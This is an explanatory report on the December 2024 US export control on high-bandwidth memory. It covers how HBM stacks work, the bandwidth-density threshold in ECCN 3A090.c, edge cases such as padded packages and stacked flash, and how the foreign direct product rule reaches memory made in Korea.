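# How the December 2024 US export control on high-bandwidth memory is designed and applied

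## What high-bandwidth memory is and why the United States controlled it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another, for use directly beside a processor. Nearly every advanced processor for artificial intelligence (AI) depends on it. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, made HBM a controlled item in its own right. Since then a company that wants to send HBM by itself to China has generally needed US government permission, even if the memory was made in South Korea. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the rule that made this change, also tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment.

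### How a stack is built

HBM is made from DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the ordinary working memory of computers, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Manufacturers make DRAM on silicon wafers, which they cut into dies, the small rectangles of circuitry inside every chip. In a conventional computer, the memory chips sit some distance from the processor, and data travels between them across the circuit board through relatively narrow channels (Grunewald and Akula, 2026, *High-Bandwidth Memory*).

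An HBM stack shortens the distance between memory and processor and lets more data move at once. The manufacturer stacks several DRAM dies, four in the first generation and as many as sixteen now, and connects them with through-silicon vias. SK hynix, the largest maker of HBM, describes these as thousands of microscopic holes in each die with vertical electrodes running through them. At the bottom of the stack is the base die, which holds no main memory and passes data between the DRAM above it and the processor. The stack and the processor both sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring between them. The short distance makes a very large number of connections practical. Each stack has 1,024 data lines in every generation up to HBM3E, and 2,048 in HBM4.

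The speed of a stack follows from that count. Multiply the number of lines by the bits each can carry per second, divide by eight to turn bits into bytes, and the result is the stack's bandwidth. For HBM3 that means 1,024 lines at 6.4 gigabits per second, or 819 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give the maximum figures for each generation:

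| Generation | Introduced | Data lines | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Largest stack (gibibytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 128 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 307 | 8 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 461 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 819 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 1,254 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 64 |

Earlier generations of high-bandwidth memory used a base die made with DRAM manufacturing methods. HBM4 uses one made with a logic process, the kind used to make processors, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026). This lets the stack include circuits that used to sit in the processor, such as parts of the memory controller, and *Beyond Host-Side Control* (2026) reports that some custom designs already do this. Moving these circuits into the stack makes it harder for a regulator to define where memory ends and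 a processor begins.

### Why a fast processor waits on slow memory

A memory's capacity is how much data it holds, and its bandwidth is how much it can deliver per second. One memory can have more capacity than another but far less bandwidth. Ma and Patterson compare an ordinary 64 GB DDR5 server module with a 48 GB stack of HBM4. The module holds a third more data but delivers 51 GB/s, while the stack delivers 1,638 GB/s. Reading out the full contents takes about 1.25 seconds for the module and 0.03 seconds for the stack.

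This matters because of how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce text. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, divide the work into two phases. First the processor takes in the user's whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. Then it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, from memory again, and it uses each weight only once per fetch.

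A calculation from their figures shows the scale of the difference. The weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B model take up 140 GB at 16-bit precision. Eight stacks of HBM3E, the number on Nvidia's B100 processor, deliver about 10,000 GB/s at HBM3E's top speed, so reading the weights once takes 14 milliseconds and a single user can get at most 72 tokens per second. With eight DDR5 modules instead, the limit drops to about three tokens per second, however fast the processor is.

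Patel and Singh express the same constraint with the roofline model, in which the achievable speed of a computation is the smaller of *P* and *B* × *I*. *P* is the processor's peak arithmetic speed, *B* is the memory bandwidth and *I* is the number of operations the computation performs per byte it fetches. When a model generates text for one user, *I* is about 1, because each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. With 10,000 GB/s of bandwidth, the processor performs about 10 trillion operations per second. If its rated peak is 1,000 trillion, 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

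Operators recover some of the loss by serving many users together, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. But the processor also keeps a separate record of each conversation and rereads it at every token, and grouping users does not reduce that traffic. For Llama 3 70B, this record can grow to 43 GB in a conversation of 128,000 tokens. Memory bandwidth has also fallen further behind arithmetic speed over time. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

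BIS drew on this bottleneck when it justified the control, and wrote that HBM is critical to both training and running AI models. The engineering case is stronger for running them, because training resembles the first phase, in which arithmetic is often the limit. Developers still use processors with HBM to train large models.

### Memory and processor come from different factories

A regulator can control HBM separately from the processor because it is a separate product, made by a separate company. The memory maker etches the vias and fills them with copper, thins the wafers, stacks the dies and tests each finished stack. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, explains that SK hynix runs this last test because a faulty stack found later would already have taken up costly space on an interposer. After the test, a packaging company sets the stacks and the processor side by side and joins them.

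TechInsights took apart an Nvidia Hopper processor package measuring 58 by 55 millimetres and found six HBM3 stacks from SK hynix inside (*SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*). For Nvidia's processors of this generation, the Taiwanese company TSMC both manufactures the logic die and does the packaging. In *Export Controls and HBM*, the analyst Ray Wang estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for CoWoS, the leading method of joining HBM to processors.

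Each HBM stack is finished and tested before it becomes part of an AI chip, so it can be sold and shipped separately. Grunewald and Akula identify this as the feature that lets a government target HBM at all. Few companies sell HBM, which also makes it easier to control. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States account for 97 percent of HBM wafer production.

### The export law a reader needs

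BIS controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR include the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive items in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). HBM falls under 3A090.c. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for physical goods (D would mean software and E technology), and 090 for the entry on advanced computing chips. Paragraphs .a and .b cover processors. Paragraph .c, which BIS added in December 2024, covers memory with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre of area.

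The rules can apply to three kinds of movement. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, which BIS also calls an "export from abroad" when the goods were made outside the United States. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. BIS gives the example of a chipmaking tool that goes first to a warehouse and later to the factory that was always its intended user. The second leg is not a transfer, because neither the user nor the use has changed. If goods in a Chinese warehouse go to a different company from the one the exporter intended, that is a transfer and can need its own licence.

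A listing creates a licence requirement for certain destinations, not an outright ban. The shipper has to apply to BIS and wait for an answer, unless a standing permission in the EAR (a "license exception") covers the case. How strict the control is therefore depends on how BIS intends to judge applications. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, points out that the "prohibition" on selling advanced HBM to China is a licence requirement combined with a policy of presuming denial.

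BIS sorts destinations into Country Groups. The important one for HBM is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. CSIS counts 24 of them, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. Macau is not in the group, so BIS names it separately each time. BIS does not have to do this for Hong Kong, which has the same licence requirements as mainland China. Country Group A:5 consists of close US partners, and several provisions are easier on companies headquartered there.

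### What the 2022 and 2023 rules left out

In October 2022, BIS created entry 3A090 through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) to keep advanced AI processors out of China. As then worded, the entry excluded memory in two ways. It covered a chip only if the chip combined very high arithmetic performance with very fast links "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories". HBM is made of DRAM, which is volatile memory, so the connection between a processor and its HBM did not count toward the link speed. A stack of HBM on its own also had no arithmetic performance to measure.

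The 2022 rule did affect memory, by restricting the tools used to make it. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), Kendler, then the official in charge of export administration at BIS, explained that US companies could no longer freely supply tools to Chinese factories capable of making advanced chips. For DRAM, "advanced" meant a half-pitch (a measure of how finely a manufacturer can draw the circuit lines) of 18 nanometres or less. The rule limited what Chinese factories could make, but not what Chinese companies could buy from Korea. BIS acknowledged in 2024 that the half-pitch criterion had a weakness even as a limit on factories, because a manufacturer could fit more memory into the same area by stacking dies, without changing the half-pitch. BIS then replaced the criterion with limits on the area of a memory cell and on the amount of memory per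 square millimetre.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the processor entry, replacing the old criteria with simpler paragraphs .a and .b, and extended the licence requirement from China to a much longer list of countries. The entry still had no paragraph covering memory. According to CSIS, some HBM sales were restricted in these years because of the buyer or its intended use of the goods, but never on a strategically important scale.

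Before the December 2024 control, US law blocked sales of the best foreign AI processors to China but not sales of HBM, which makes up about half the production cost of an AI chip. Huawei designs its own AI processors, the Ascend 910B and 910C, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can produce the logic dies, but neither company supplied the memory. According to CSIS, Huawei got its HBM from the same companies as everyone else, chiefly Samsung. A Chinese firm that could no longer buy Nvidia's best processors could therefore use a domestic substitute containing Korean memory.

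### The reason BIS gave

BIS justified the new paragraph in the 2024 rule by stating that "indigenous PRC advanced computing ICs rely upon imported HBM" (PRC is the People's Republic of China, and ICs are integrated circuits, or chips). The paragraph is meant to slow China's attempts to make advanced AI chips at home. BIS also made a broader security argument, that the AI models such chips support could serve military and intelligence work, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, strengthen cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. In the accompanying announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), BIS said the whole package was meant to slow China's development of advanced AI and impair its effort to build its own semiconductor industry.

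The factual premise was sound at the time. Wang, writing in December 2024, put China's leading DRAM maker, CXMT, six to eight years behind the leaders. CXMT had only recently begun mass-producing HBM2, which Samsung had been making since 2016. Wang also reports that Chinese AI processors used about 1 percent of the world's HBM in 2024, most of it from Samsung, and that China accounted for 20 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because Samsung was one of two companies that together held over 90 percent of the market. Stockpiling may explain part of the difference, since memory that Chinese companies bought and stored would not count as used in processors. Either way, China bought a small part of the world's supply, and its chip designers had no domestic source of comparable quality.

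The consequences of this dependence are more debatable. Wang expected the control to push Chinese chip designers towards domestic memory, giving companies like CXMT the customers and investment they had lacked. BIS could accept that and still defend the rule, because it claimed only to slow China down. The disagreement is over whether the United States gains more from the years in which Chinese processors have to make do with scarcer or older memory than it loses by encouraging a Chinese HBM industry.

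### Dates, and the questions a shipper faces

The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, the day BIS announced it, and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 5 December. But companies did not have to comply with the HBM controls until 31 December. BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it became law before the public could comment, which they could do until 31 January 2025.

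As a concession to industry, BIS allowed four weeks between the control's effective date and its compliance date. BIS had already argued in 2023, when defending the abrupt start of its first chip controls, that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Grunewald and Akula cite reports that Chinese companies used the shorter delay in December 2024 to stockpile.

BIS has only a few hundred employees to watch over trillions of dollars of exports, as CSIS points out, so the first judgement on almost every shipment falls to the company making it. For a consignment of HBM that company has to work through five questions:

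1. **Is the memory above the threshold?** The answer depends on bandwidth divided by area, and on which area one measures.
2. **Does US law reach it?** For a stack that leaves the United States the answer is plainly yes. For one made in Korea it depends on the US technology, software or tools behind its manufacture.
3. **Who is buying, and where?** The destination matters, and so does the location of the headquarters of the buyer and of its ultimate parent company.
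4. **Does a standing permission cover the shipment?** Some less dense HBM can travel without an individual licence, under conditions on the seller, the packaging site and the return of the goods.
5. **Has someone already packaged the memory with a processor?** If so, the control on loose HBM generally falls away, and the classification of the finished chip decides whether the shipment needs a licence.

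## Measuring a memory stack against the threshold

Measuring a stack against the threshold means dividing its bandwidth by its area. Deciding which bandwidth and area to use is harder than the division, but for almost every stack on sale today, any reasonable choice puts the stack on the same side of the threshold.

### The definition

The entry covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" greater than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS reprinted it in full in February 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A technical note gives the formula:

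**memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the package or stack (mm²)**

Micron's *Integrating and Operating HBM2E Memory* describes an HBM2E stack with 1,024 data lines, each carrying 3.2 gigabits per second, for a total bandwidth of 410 GB/s. The stack measures at most 11 by 10 millimetres, or 110 square millimetres, so it delivers at least 3.7 GB/s per square millimetre. The control applies only above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, so it covers this stack by a wide margin but would not cover one at exactly 2.

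If the stack is already in its own package, the exporter has to use the bandwidth of the packaged device and the area of the whole package. The package is larger than the stack, so this gives a lower result.

Under the technical note, any DRAM chip with a density above 2 counts as HBM, whatever the manufacturer calls it. JEDEC, the trade organisation that sets standards for DRAM, publishes a standard for each generation of HBM. A maker that departed from the standard, for example by changing the number of data lines or the arrangement of the connections, would still be making HBM under the note if the density stayed above 2. The note treats memory that shares a package with a processor separately, according to what the finished part mainly does. A stack remains controlled when the only logic attached to it is an interface.

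The formula does not include a stack's capacity or height. Micron sells its HBM2E in a four-layer version that holds 8 GB and an eight-layer version that holds 16 GB. Both have the same bandwidth and footprint, so both come to 3.7, although an AI developer would much prefer the 16 GB version because it can hold twice as much of a model. The "memory density" limit that BIS applies to DRAM factories is a separate measure, despite the similar name.

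The definition is less precise about the clock speed at which to measure bandwidth. Micron's HBM2E accepts any clock frequency from 50 MHz up to its rated maximum of 1.6 GHz. At 50 MHz it would deliver about 13 GB/s, or 0.1 GB/s per square millimetre. If exporters could choose the slowest setting, the control would cover nothing, so the rated maximum is the only sensible reading. BIS did not state this for memory, although for processors the same entry requires the highest arithmetic speed theoretically possible, which BIS assumes is the highest figure the manufacturer claims.

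Error correction creates a smaller uncertainty of the same kind. Micron's stack has 128 additional lines that can carry error-correction bits. Counting them would raise the bandwidth from 410 to 461 GB/s and the density from 3.7 to 4.2. Micron leaves them out of its headline figure, and an exporter who works from the data sheet will do the same.

This definition still appears to be the law in December 2026. The latest major chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to the definition of HBM among the rule's main changes. The new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies leaves out 3A090.c.

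### Why BIS divided by area

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in the December 2024 rule that it limited bandwidth density, rather than bandwidth per stack, so that the control would still apply if a chip used "a larger quantity of smaller HBM chips at little additional cost".

The first two generations of HBM show the problem. *JEDEC Publishes HBM2 Specification as Samsung Begins Mass Production of Chips* (Shilov, 2016) gives the dimensions of SK hynix's stacks. The first-generation stack delivered 128 GB/s and measured 5.48 by 7.29 millimetres, or 40 square millimetres. The HBM2 stack delivered 256 GB/s and measured 7.75 by 11.87 millimetres, or 92 square millimetres.

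If BIS had required a licence for any stack faster than 200 GB/s, the HBM2 stack would have needed one but the older stack would not. A designer could then have put two of the older stacks side by side to get the same 256 GB/s. Together they take up 80 square millimetres, less than the single HBM2 stack. Designers were already combining stacks this way for commercial reasons. AMD's Fiji graphics processor, for example, used four first-generation stacks to reach 512 GB/s.

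A manufacturer can't get under a density limit by splitting a stack into smaller ones. If it replaces one stack of bandwidth *B* and area *A* with *n* stacks, each with bandwidth *B*/*n* and area *A*/*n*, each small stack has a density of (*B*/*n*) ÷ (*A*/*n*) = *B*/*A*, the same as the original. In the example above, the first-generation stack has a density of 3.2 and the HBM2 stack 2.8, so both need a licence.

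BIS's phrase "at little additional cost" is fair when the small stacks are about as dense as the large one they replace, but less so when they come from a much older generation. Four of the stacks in AMD's Fiji held 4 GB in total, while two of Samsung's first HBM2 stacks had the same combined bandwidth and held 8 GB. Matching the 2,048 GB/s of one HBM4 stack would take sixteen first-generation stacks, which would cover about 640 square millimetres of interposer, compared with about 140 for the HBM4 stack. Larger interposers cost more, as Shilov points out, and there is limited room next to a processor. Density therefore also measures how much bandwidth a designer can fit into that space, a second merit that BIS did not mention.

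BIS also said it chose a density threshold because it covers HBM, which is built for very high bandwidth, but not general consumer-grade DRAM, which isn't.

For finished processors, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses total bandwidth, without dividing by area. It considers some applications to sell AI processors to China case by case, provided that, among other conditions, the processor's "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 GB/s (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Eight HBM3 stacks at 819 GB/s each would exceed this limit, with a total of 6,554 GB/s, and so would sixteen stacks at half the speed. BIS cannot apply the same test to stacks sold separately, because it cannot know how many the buyer will put beside one processor.

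### The density of each generation

The table applies the formula to all six generations. The last column is the second divided by the third.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Footprint (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 128 | 40 | 3.2 |
| HBM2, 2016 top speed | 256 | 92 | 2.8 |
| HBM2, 2018 top speed | 307 | 92 (assumed) | 3.3 |
| HBM2E | 410–460 | 110 | 3.7–4.2 |
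| HBM3 | 819 | 110–136 | 6.0–7.4 |
| HBM3E | 1,024–1,254 | 110–136 | 7.5–11.4 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 136–141 | 14.5–15.1 |

Most of the bandwidths come from Ma and Patterson. Tom's Hardware's *HBM3 Spec Reaches 819 GBps of Bandwidth and 64GB of Capacity* adds a lower figure for HBM2E, 410 GB/s.

Sources give different bandwidths for HBM3E. SK hynix uses 1,024 GB/s in a presentation covered by ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Siemens (2026) gives a maximum of 1,180 GB/s, and Ma and Patterson list 1,254 GB/s. Micron advertises more than 1.2 terabytes per second, with lines running at more than 9.2 gigabits per second. The figures differ because of speed grades and some rounding, but the differences don't affect classification, since even the lowest puts a stack at several times the threshold.

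Footprints are harder to find. The table uses SK hynix's figures for the first two generations and Micron's for HBM2E. ServeTheHome reports that SK hynix's stacks grew from 10 by 11 millimetres to 12.4 by 11 with HBM4, so the table places HBM3 and HBM3E somewhere between those two sizes. A footprint of 121 square millimetres, near the middle of the range, would give HBM3 a density of 6.8.

Density fell from 3.2 in HBM to 2.8 in HBM2 because SK hynix doubled the bandwidth but more than doubled the area. The larger stack had room for 8-gigabit DRAM dies, up from 2-gigabit dies in HBM. Density has risen quickly since then, because the speed of each line went from 2 gigabits per second in early HBM2 to more than 9 in HBM3E, while the area grew by less than half. HBM4 then doubled the number of lines.

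HBM4 is the largest stack so far, and a larger footprint lowers the bandwidth density. ServeTheHome reports two sizes from the same presentation, 12.4 by 11 millimetres and 12.8 by 11, which give areas of about 136 and 141 square millimetres. That is about a quarter more area than HBM2E, but HBM4 has roughly five times the bandwidth, so its density is about four times HBM2E's. HBM4 would have to cover more than 1,000 square millimetres before its density dropped to 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. HBM4E will probably be denser still, since Samsung expects it to deliver higher throughput in the same footprint.

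### Where the cut-offs of 2 and 3.3 fall

The control covers the original HBM and HBM2, not just "HBM2E and later", as a common shorthand holds. The original HBM has a density of 3.2, and ordinary HBM2 has a density of 2.8. A slower grade of HBM2, which ran at 1.6 gigabits per second per line and delivered 205 GB/s, has a density of 2.2 on SK hynix's footprint, which is still above the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that all HBM stacks in production in December 2024 exceeded the threshold, and the published dimensions support this.

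The mistake matters because China's own CXMT was then only beginning to mass-produce HBM2. If the control had started at HBM2E, Chinese chip designers could have kept importing large quantities of Korean HBM2 without a licence. With the threshold at 2, they cannot import any older generation without one.

The shorthand probably comes from a second number in the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows some shipments to packaging sites without an individual licence, but only for memory with a density below 3.3. BIS described memory at or above 3.3 as more sensitive but did not explain how it chose the figure. It probably wanted to separate ordinary HBM2 from HBM2E, since 3.3 is almost midway between the table's 2.8 for HBM2 and the roughly 3.7 where HBM2E starts. First-generation HBM, at 3.2, is also below the line.

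The fastest HBM2 does not fit this division. In December 2018 JEDEC raised the top speed of HBM2 to 2.4 gigabits per second per line, which gives 307.2 GB/s. According to PC Perspective's *JEDEC Updates HBM Standard With 24GB Capacity and Faster Speed* (2018), this brought the standard up to the level of Samsung's existing Aquabolt product. A stack with this bandwidth and a footprint of 91.99 square millimetres would have a density of 3.34 GB/s per square millimetre, which is just over the second threshold, so it could not use the exception.

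That result assumes that Samsung's stack has the same footprint as SK hynix's, and a small difference would reverse it. The density falls to the 3.3 threshold at 93.1 square millimetres, so a stack only 0.15 millimetres longer than SK hynix's would fall below it. The 2018 update also added a new footprint option for stacks with more layers and denser dies, and AnandTech's *JEDEC Updates HBM Spec to Boost Capacity & Performance* noted that JEDEC had not yet settled the physical dimensions of the twelve-layer version. A stack with the same 307 GB/s and HBM2E's footprint of 110 square millimetres would have a density of only 2.8.

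Two HBM2 products of equal speed can therefore receive different treatment because one is slightly larger, so an exporter has to work from the actual dimensions rather than the name of the generation. The result could even depend on whether the exporter uses nominal or maximum dimensions, and BIS has not specified which to use. HBM2E doesn't raise this difficulty because, at 410 GB/s, a stack would need an area of more than 124 square millimetres to fall below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. That is about 13 percent more than Micron's maximum area.

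### Graphics and phone memory

BIS wanted a threshold that would exclude ordinary memory, and this one does. The closest competitor to HBM is GDDR, the memory on most graphics cards. In Micron's comparison, a GDDR6 chip has 32 data lines running at 16 gigabits per second, for a bandwidth of 64 GB/s. To exceed 2 GB/s per square millimetre, its package would have to be smaller than 32 square millimetres, which is smaller than even the original HBM stack. If the package were the size of an HBM2E stack, its density would be about 0.6 GB/s per square millimetre. At the same size, GDDR6X, a faster variant running at up to 24 gigabits per second, would reach 0.9. Actual graphics memory packages are larger than an HBM2E stack, so their densities are lower.

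The difference in bandwidth comes from the wiring. A GDDR chip is mounted on a circuit board, and Micron puts the practical limit for such boards at about 384 data lines per processor. A single HBM stack has 1,024 data lines because it connects through a silicon interposer, which can carry much finer wires than a circuit board. GDDR makes up some of the difference by running each line faster, but this uses more power.

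LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and thin laptops, is also limited by a narrow interface. Tom's Hardware's *HBM roadmaps for Micron, Samsung, and SK hynix* groups it with GDDR and standard DDR memory, which use interfaces of 128 to 512 bits for a whole system. An LPDDR package with 64 data lines and an area of 110 square millimetres would need more than 27 gigabits per second on every line to exceed the threshold, which is faster than GDDR6X.

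Graphics memory falls below 1, while the slowest HBM2 is at about 2.2. BIS set the threshold at 2, near the top of that gap, so conventional memory can roughly double in bandwidth density before the control applies to it. If a future graphics or phone memory chip exceeds the threshold, it will legally count as HBM, whatever its maker calls it, because the technical note covers all DRAM above 2. BIS acknowledged in the 2024 rule that covered memory may in some cases go into consumer electronics that raise no concern about advanced AI.

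### Slower stacks and larger packages

A manufacturer that wanted to bring its memory under one of the cut-offs could reduce the bandwidth or increase the area.

Reducing the bandwidth means selling a stack with a lower rated speed. An HBM2E stack of 110 square millimetres falls below 3.3 if its lines run at no more than 2.8 gigabits per second instead of 3.2, a loss of about an eighth. A manufacturer could plausibly do this to qualify for the exception. To escape the control entirely, the same stack would have to slow to 1.7 gigabits per second, and an HBM3E stack would have to run at roughly a fifth of its normal speed. A buyer might hope to raise the speed again afterwards, since the silicon would be the same. The missing instruction about maximum bandwidth could matter here, because BIS has not stated whether a limit that the seller sets on the stack counts.

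A more serious weakness is that the area can be increased. A stack's own footprint is hard to change, but for a packaged stack the whole package counts, and a package can be almost any size. The next table shows how large a package would have to be for a single stack to reach each cut-off.

| Stack in the package | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Package area at a density of 3.3 (mm²) | Package area at a density of 2 (mm²) |
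|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | already below 3.3 | 128 |
| HBM2E | 410 | 124 | 205 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 248 | 410 |
| HBM3E | 1,180 | 358 | 590 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 621 | 1,024 |

These sizes are plausible. A package for one HBM2E stack would have a density of 2 if it measured a little over 14 millimetres on each side, and one for HBM4 would at 32 millimetres on each side. The Nvidia Hopper package that TechInsights took apart is far bigger, at 3,190 square millimetres. Its six stacks would deliver 4,915 GB/s at the full speed of the HBM3 standard, giving the package a density of only 1.5. The same six stacks in a package of that size without the processor would not, on a literal reading, count as HBM under 3A090.c.

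It is less clear that such a product would be useful. An ordinary circuit board is limited to about 384 data lines, while six stacks need 6,144 in total, so a buyer who mounted the product on one could not use most of the bandwidth. If the package had only a few hundred external connections, the device would be slow, and its low density would accurately reflect that.

The buyer would do better to remove the stacks and mount them on a new interposer beside a processor. This is difficult with normal assembly methods. Micron's HBM2E stack has 6,303 connecting bumps, about 55 micrometres apart, and Micron writes that joints on a silicon interposer can't be reworked the way a faulty chip on a circuit board can be replaced. If the built-in repair features can't fix a bad joint, the assembler has to scrap the processor and all the memory with it. Manufacturers normally want their joints to last,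 but a seller who expected the customer to remove the stacks could choose a joint that separates more easily.

BIS guarded against padding more carefully in its processor rules than in its memory rule, which counts the whole package area, including any empty space. The processor rules use "performance density", which is total processing performance (the EAR measure of a processor's peak arithmetic speed) divided by "applicable die area". That area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised structures found in advanced chips, so a designer cannot lower the figure by adding cheap silicon from an older process or by using a bigger package.

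BIS did not explain the difference. It may have wanted a number that shippers can check without opening the package. But manufacturers know the size of their stacks, and a definition based on the area of the memory alone would remove the advantage of an oversized package.

### Hybrid-bonded DRAM

In current HBM, small solder bumps connect each die to the next. Memory makers plan to replace the bumps with hybrid bonding, which joins the dies directly. According to ServeTheHome's account of an SK hynix presentation, the manufacturer places one die on another at room temperature, then heats them above 200 degrees Celsius so that copper bonds to copper and silicon dioxide to silicon dioxide. SK hynix expects this to allow stacks of twenty or more dies, with connections less than 18 micrometres apart. Samsung is preparing its own version.

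Adding more layers to a stack will not change its classification, because the formula does not include capacity. Hybrid bonding places connections closer together, and halving the distance between them fits four times as many in the same area. If designers use some of the extra connections to carry more data, the stack's bandwidth density will rise. Hybrid-bonded HBM would then be further above the threshold than today's HBM, and a version that departed from the JEDEC standard would still be covered.

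A single DRAM die intended for bonding directly onto a processor is a harder case. A die of 100 square millimetres with 4,096 data connections, each running at only 1 gigabit per second, would deliver 512 GB/s. Its density would be 5.1 GB/s per square millimetre, higher than that of any HBM2E stack. The technical note covers DRAM integrated circuits in general, which suggests that this die would need a licence. However, the formula uses the area of "the package or stack", and a bare die is neither. The control probably still applies, since BIS was concerned with bandwidth in a small space and included the sentence about non-JEDEC memory to catch unusual designs. An exporter who shipped such dies to China without asking BIS first would be taking a considerable risk.

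### Stacked flash memory

Flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, keeps its contents without power and stores more data in a given area than DRAM, but is slower. Several groups want to stack it like HBM and place it beside a processor. Ma and Patterson list this "high-bandwidth flash" as a research direction for AI hardware and describe it as having about ten times the capacity of HBM at a similar bandwidth. It would suit model weights, which a processor reads constantly but rarely changes.

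A stack of this flash memory with HBM4's footprint would easily pass the threshold, since it would need only 282 GB/s, about a seventh of HBM4's bandwidth. But it is unclear whether flash counts as "high bandwidth memory" at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its note that HBM "includes" certain DRAM circuits, and did not mention flash.

The word "includes" arguably introduces an example and leaves the category open. A stack of flash with very high bandwidth is literally high-bandwidth memory, and it could help a Chinese chip designer in much the same way as DRAM. But HBM has long been the name of a particular kind of DRAM. The sentence in question extends the term from JEDEC's HBM to other DRAM, and BIS would hardly have needed it if the term already covered every fast memory. BIS also explained the threshold in 2024 by comparing HBM with general consumer-grade DRAM, and did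 not mention other technologies.

The second argument is stronger under the current text. A company relying on it would still want a written classification from BIS, because the policy reasons for controlling fast flash are close to those for controlling HBM. BIS could remove the doubt by adding a few words to the technical note, or by replacing "dynamic random access memory" with a term that covers both DRAM and flash.

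## Why the rule reaches memory made in Korea

A bandwidth density above 2 puts a stack on the US control list, but the list applies only to goods that are "subject to the EAR". Anything that leaves the United States meets that condition. SK hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM in South Korea, and when they sell a stack to a Chinese company, it never enters the United States and no American company has to be involved. US law still applies to these sales because of the machines used in the Korean factories.

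The control reaches memory made in Korea through a foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under US export law if the maker used certain US technology, software or tools. The item need not contain anything American. The other main test for foreign goods in the EAR, the *de minimis* test, is based on how much controlled US content the finished item contains, and exempts items below a set level. A Korean stack with no US parts would be exempt under the *de minimis* test but would still come under US law through the foreign direct product rule.

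BIS's summary table from December 2024, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), lists twelve of these rules, on subjects as different as satellites, Iran and the war in Ukraine. Each has a product part, which covers what the item is and how it was made, and a second part, which covers where the item is going or who will receive it. The one for HBM is the advanced computing rule in section 734.9(h).

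### An existing rule with a new product

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the advanced computing rule, section 734.9(h), in October 2022 for AI processors, most of which are made outside the United States. BIS did not need a new rule to cover memory, because the product part of 734.9(h) applies to any item "specified in ECCN 3A090", without naming a paragraph of that entry. When BIS added HBM to the entry as paragraph .c, HBM therefore came under 734.9(h) too. BIS confirmed in the December 2024 rule that it intended this.

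Some Korean HBM sales had already come under US law. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a security concern, and in 2020 it marked Huawei and its affiliates on that list with "footnote 1". The footnote 1 rule covers any item made with listed US technology or tools if the seller knows that a marked company is a party to the sale or will use the item in its products. A Korean company that knowingly sold HBM to Huawei could therefore already have needed a licence. But the rule did not cover a sale to an unmarked Chinese chip designer, or to a middleman whose customer the seller had no reason to suspect. Adding HBM to 3A090 extended the control from named buyers to the whole Chinese market.

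### The product part

An item on the covered list can meet the product part in two ways, here called the technology route and the plant route.

Under the **technology route**, the item is the "direct product" of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR. A direct product is the immediate result of using the technology or software. If a Korean company licensed a listed American manufacturing process and followed it to make DRAM, the DRAM would be a direct product of that process.

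The **plant route** adds a step, because the US technology is used to make equipment, which then makes the memory. An item meets this test if it comes from a plant outside the United States and either the whole plant or a "major component" of it is the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a major component as equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment. It doesn't matter where the equipment was built. If an American company assembled an etching machine in Malaysia from its US designs and sold it to a factory in Korea, HBM from that factory would meet the test.

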